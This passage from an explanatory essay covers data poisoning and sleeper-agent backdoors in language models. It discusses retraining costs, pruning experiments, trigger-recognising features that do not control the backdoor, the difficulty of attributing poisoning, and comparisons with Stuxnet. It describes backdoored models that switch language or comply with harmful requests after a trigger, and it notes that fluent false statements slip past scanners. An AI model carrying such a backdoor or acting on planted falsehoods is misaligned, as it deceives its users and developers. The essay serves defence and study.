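For the same model, one pass through 11 trillion tokens of pretraining text takes about 64 million times as many calculations as one pass through the 171,000 tokens in a typical *PoisonForge* fine-tuning set. A developer who has kept the model from before fine-tuning can redo the fine-tuning with relatively little computation.

Saved copies help much less with pretraining. If 250 poisoned documents are scattered at random through the text, the first of them will appear, on average, after

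1 ÷ (250 + 1) ≈ 0.4 percent

of the run. Almost every saved copy would already contain some poison, though one from early in the run might not have enough for the attack to work. The developer also has to find the documents before deleting them. A scanner that recovers a trigger can help, because the developer can then search the training text for it, but a fluent false statement has no unusual string to search for.

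Corrective training takes less compute. But when a false fact has been planted, it can teach the model to answer direct questions correctly while leaving decisions that depend on the fact wrong, as Tian and Rizoiu found with false capitals. With a backdoor, the developer usually doesn't know which inputs to correct. *From Poisoned to Aware* proposes training a poisoned model to state its own trigger, which would help the developer find those inputs.

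The eight-country guidance also suggests pruning, which removes some of a model's weights or components and may disrupt a backdoor while somewhat reducing performance. Hughes and colleagues tested pruning on the hypothesis that a backdoor occupies a small part of the model while general knowledge is spread widely. The results partly supported this for models trained to comply with harmful requests. Removing half of the attention heads, the parts that relate one token to another, cut the attack's success rate from about 21 to 10 percent, but the models kept only about three quarters of their score on MMLU, the broad test of knowledge.

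Pruning did not single out the negative slant in the same way. Removing half of the components cut the slant from 46 to about 26 percent, but MMLU accuracy also fell, from 58 to about 44 percent. Removing 90 percent left accuracy no better than guessing and raised the slant to between 61 and 81 percent. The automatic judge that scored the answers may have read some broken text as negative, but pruning still did not repair the model.

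Finding where a model recognises its trigger doesn't necessarily help remove the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. Some internal features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not control the switch, while turning off certain other features suppressed it. An engineer who disabled the feature that best detects the trigger could therefore leave the backdoor intact.

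Reese and colleagues describe complete removal without damage to normal performance as an unsolved problem, and warn that defenders can't be certain a treated model is clean. AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors* concludes that a company should generally discard a model that the scanner flags. This advice is reasonable for someone who downloaded the model for free, but much less welcome to a developer who paid to train it.

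### Attribution

Investigators trace software intrusions through logs, servers and malware, which may share code with earlier attacks, though attackers can fake these clues. Someone who poisons a model by posting false text for a crawler to collect doesn't break into any system, and the model's weights don't record who wrote the training text.

Provenance records can narrow the search. If a vendor logs which contractor submitted each fine-tuning example, an investigator who finds ten bad examples can see whose account they came from. But the contractor may have copied the text from somewhere else, or someone may have stolen the account. The fragments that Microsoft's scanner extracts could help locate the bad examples.

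Even finding a trigger doesn't prove that there was an attacker. The TrojAI programme found that models can develop similar weaknesses on their own, for instance by associating cows with grass because most pictures of cows show them in fields. Reese and colleagues call these "natural Trojans" and note that an attacker could exploit them too. Haselhorst and colleagues are similarly careful about the two Chinese models, because their test detected a difference on political questions but can't show that anyone installed the behaviour deliberately.

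This makes official statements about real attacks hard to assess. The eight-country guidance says that hostile actors are already poisoning AI training data, and refers to earlier joint reporting and to 2025 research reporting that several organisations had been victims. But it doesn't name a model, a victim or an attacker.

### The case against a sharp distinction

Many poisoning attacks could begin with an ordinary break-in, and conventional security is the best defence against these. An intruder who steals an employee's password can edit a dataset, replace a model or change a retrieval library. Access controls could keep the intruder out, a signature check would reveal a change made after signing, and a change log would help the company find what to undo.

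Conventional attacks can also deceive people about whether a system is working. Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, sabotaged uranium-enrichment centrifuges at Natanz in Iran by changing their speed while showing operators normal readings. This closely fits Libicki's definition of a semantic attack and resembles his example of a nuclear plant with false sensor data. Yet the worm spread by conventional means, including infected USB drives and previously unknown flaws in Windows.

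The main security frameworks don't separate the two subjects either. NIST includes poisoning in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, and MITRE ATLAS lists it as a technique. OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, ranks data and model poisoning among the top ten risks for applications built on language models. The eight-country guidance links data poisoning to five entries in NIST's taxonomy and low-quality data to none, because nobody intends low-quality data as an attack. A company that already uses these frameworks to manage software risks can add poisoning to its list.

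There are good practical reasons to use these tools, but they mostly protect data from unauthorised changes. A valid signature shows who supplied a text and that nobody has changed it since, but not whether it is true. The eight-country guidance acknowledges part of this limit, noting that such checks verify data only against its source and don't cover changes made before publication. Stuxnet's creators got around even the check on who supplied a file by signing some of theirs with keys stolen from two Taiwanese companies.

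Once researchers had found Stuxnet, they could take its code apart and see what it did to the centrifuges, and antivirus companies could update their programs to recognise it. But a false dose in a properly signed medical dataset contains no code to analyse. Everyone who accessed the dataset may have been authorised to do so, and every entry in the change log may be correct. To find the error, somebody has to check the dose against a drug database or ask a pharmacist.
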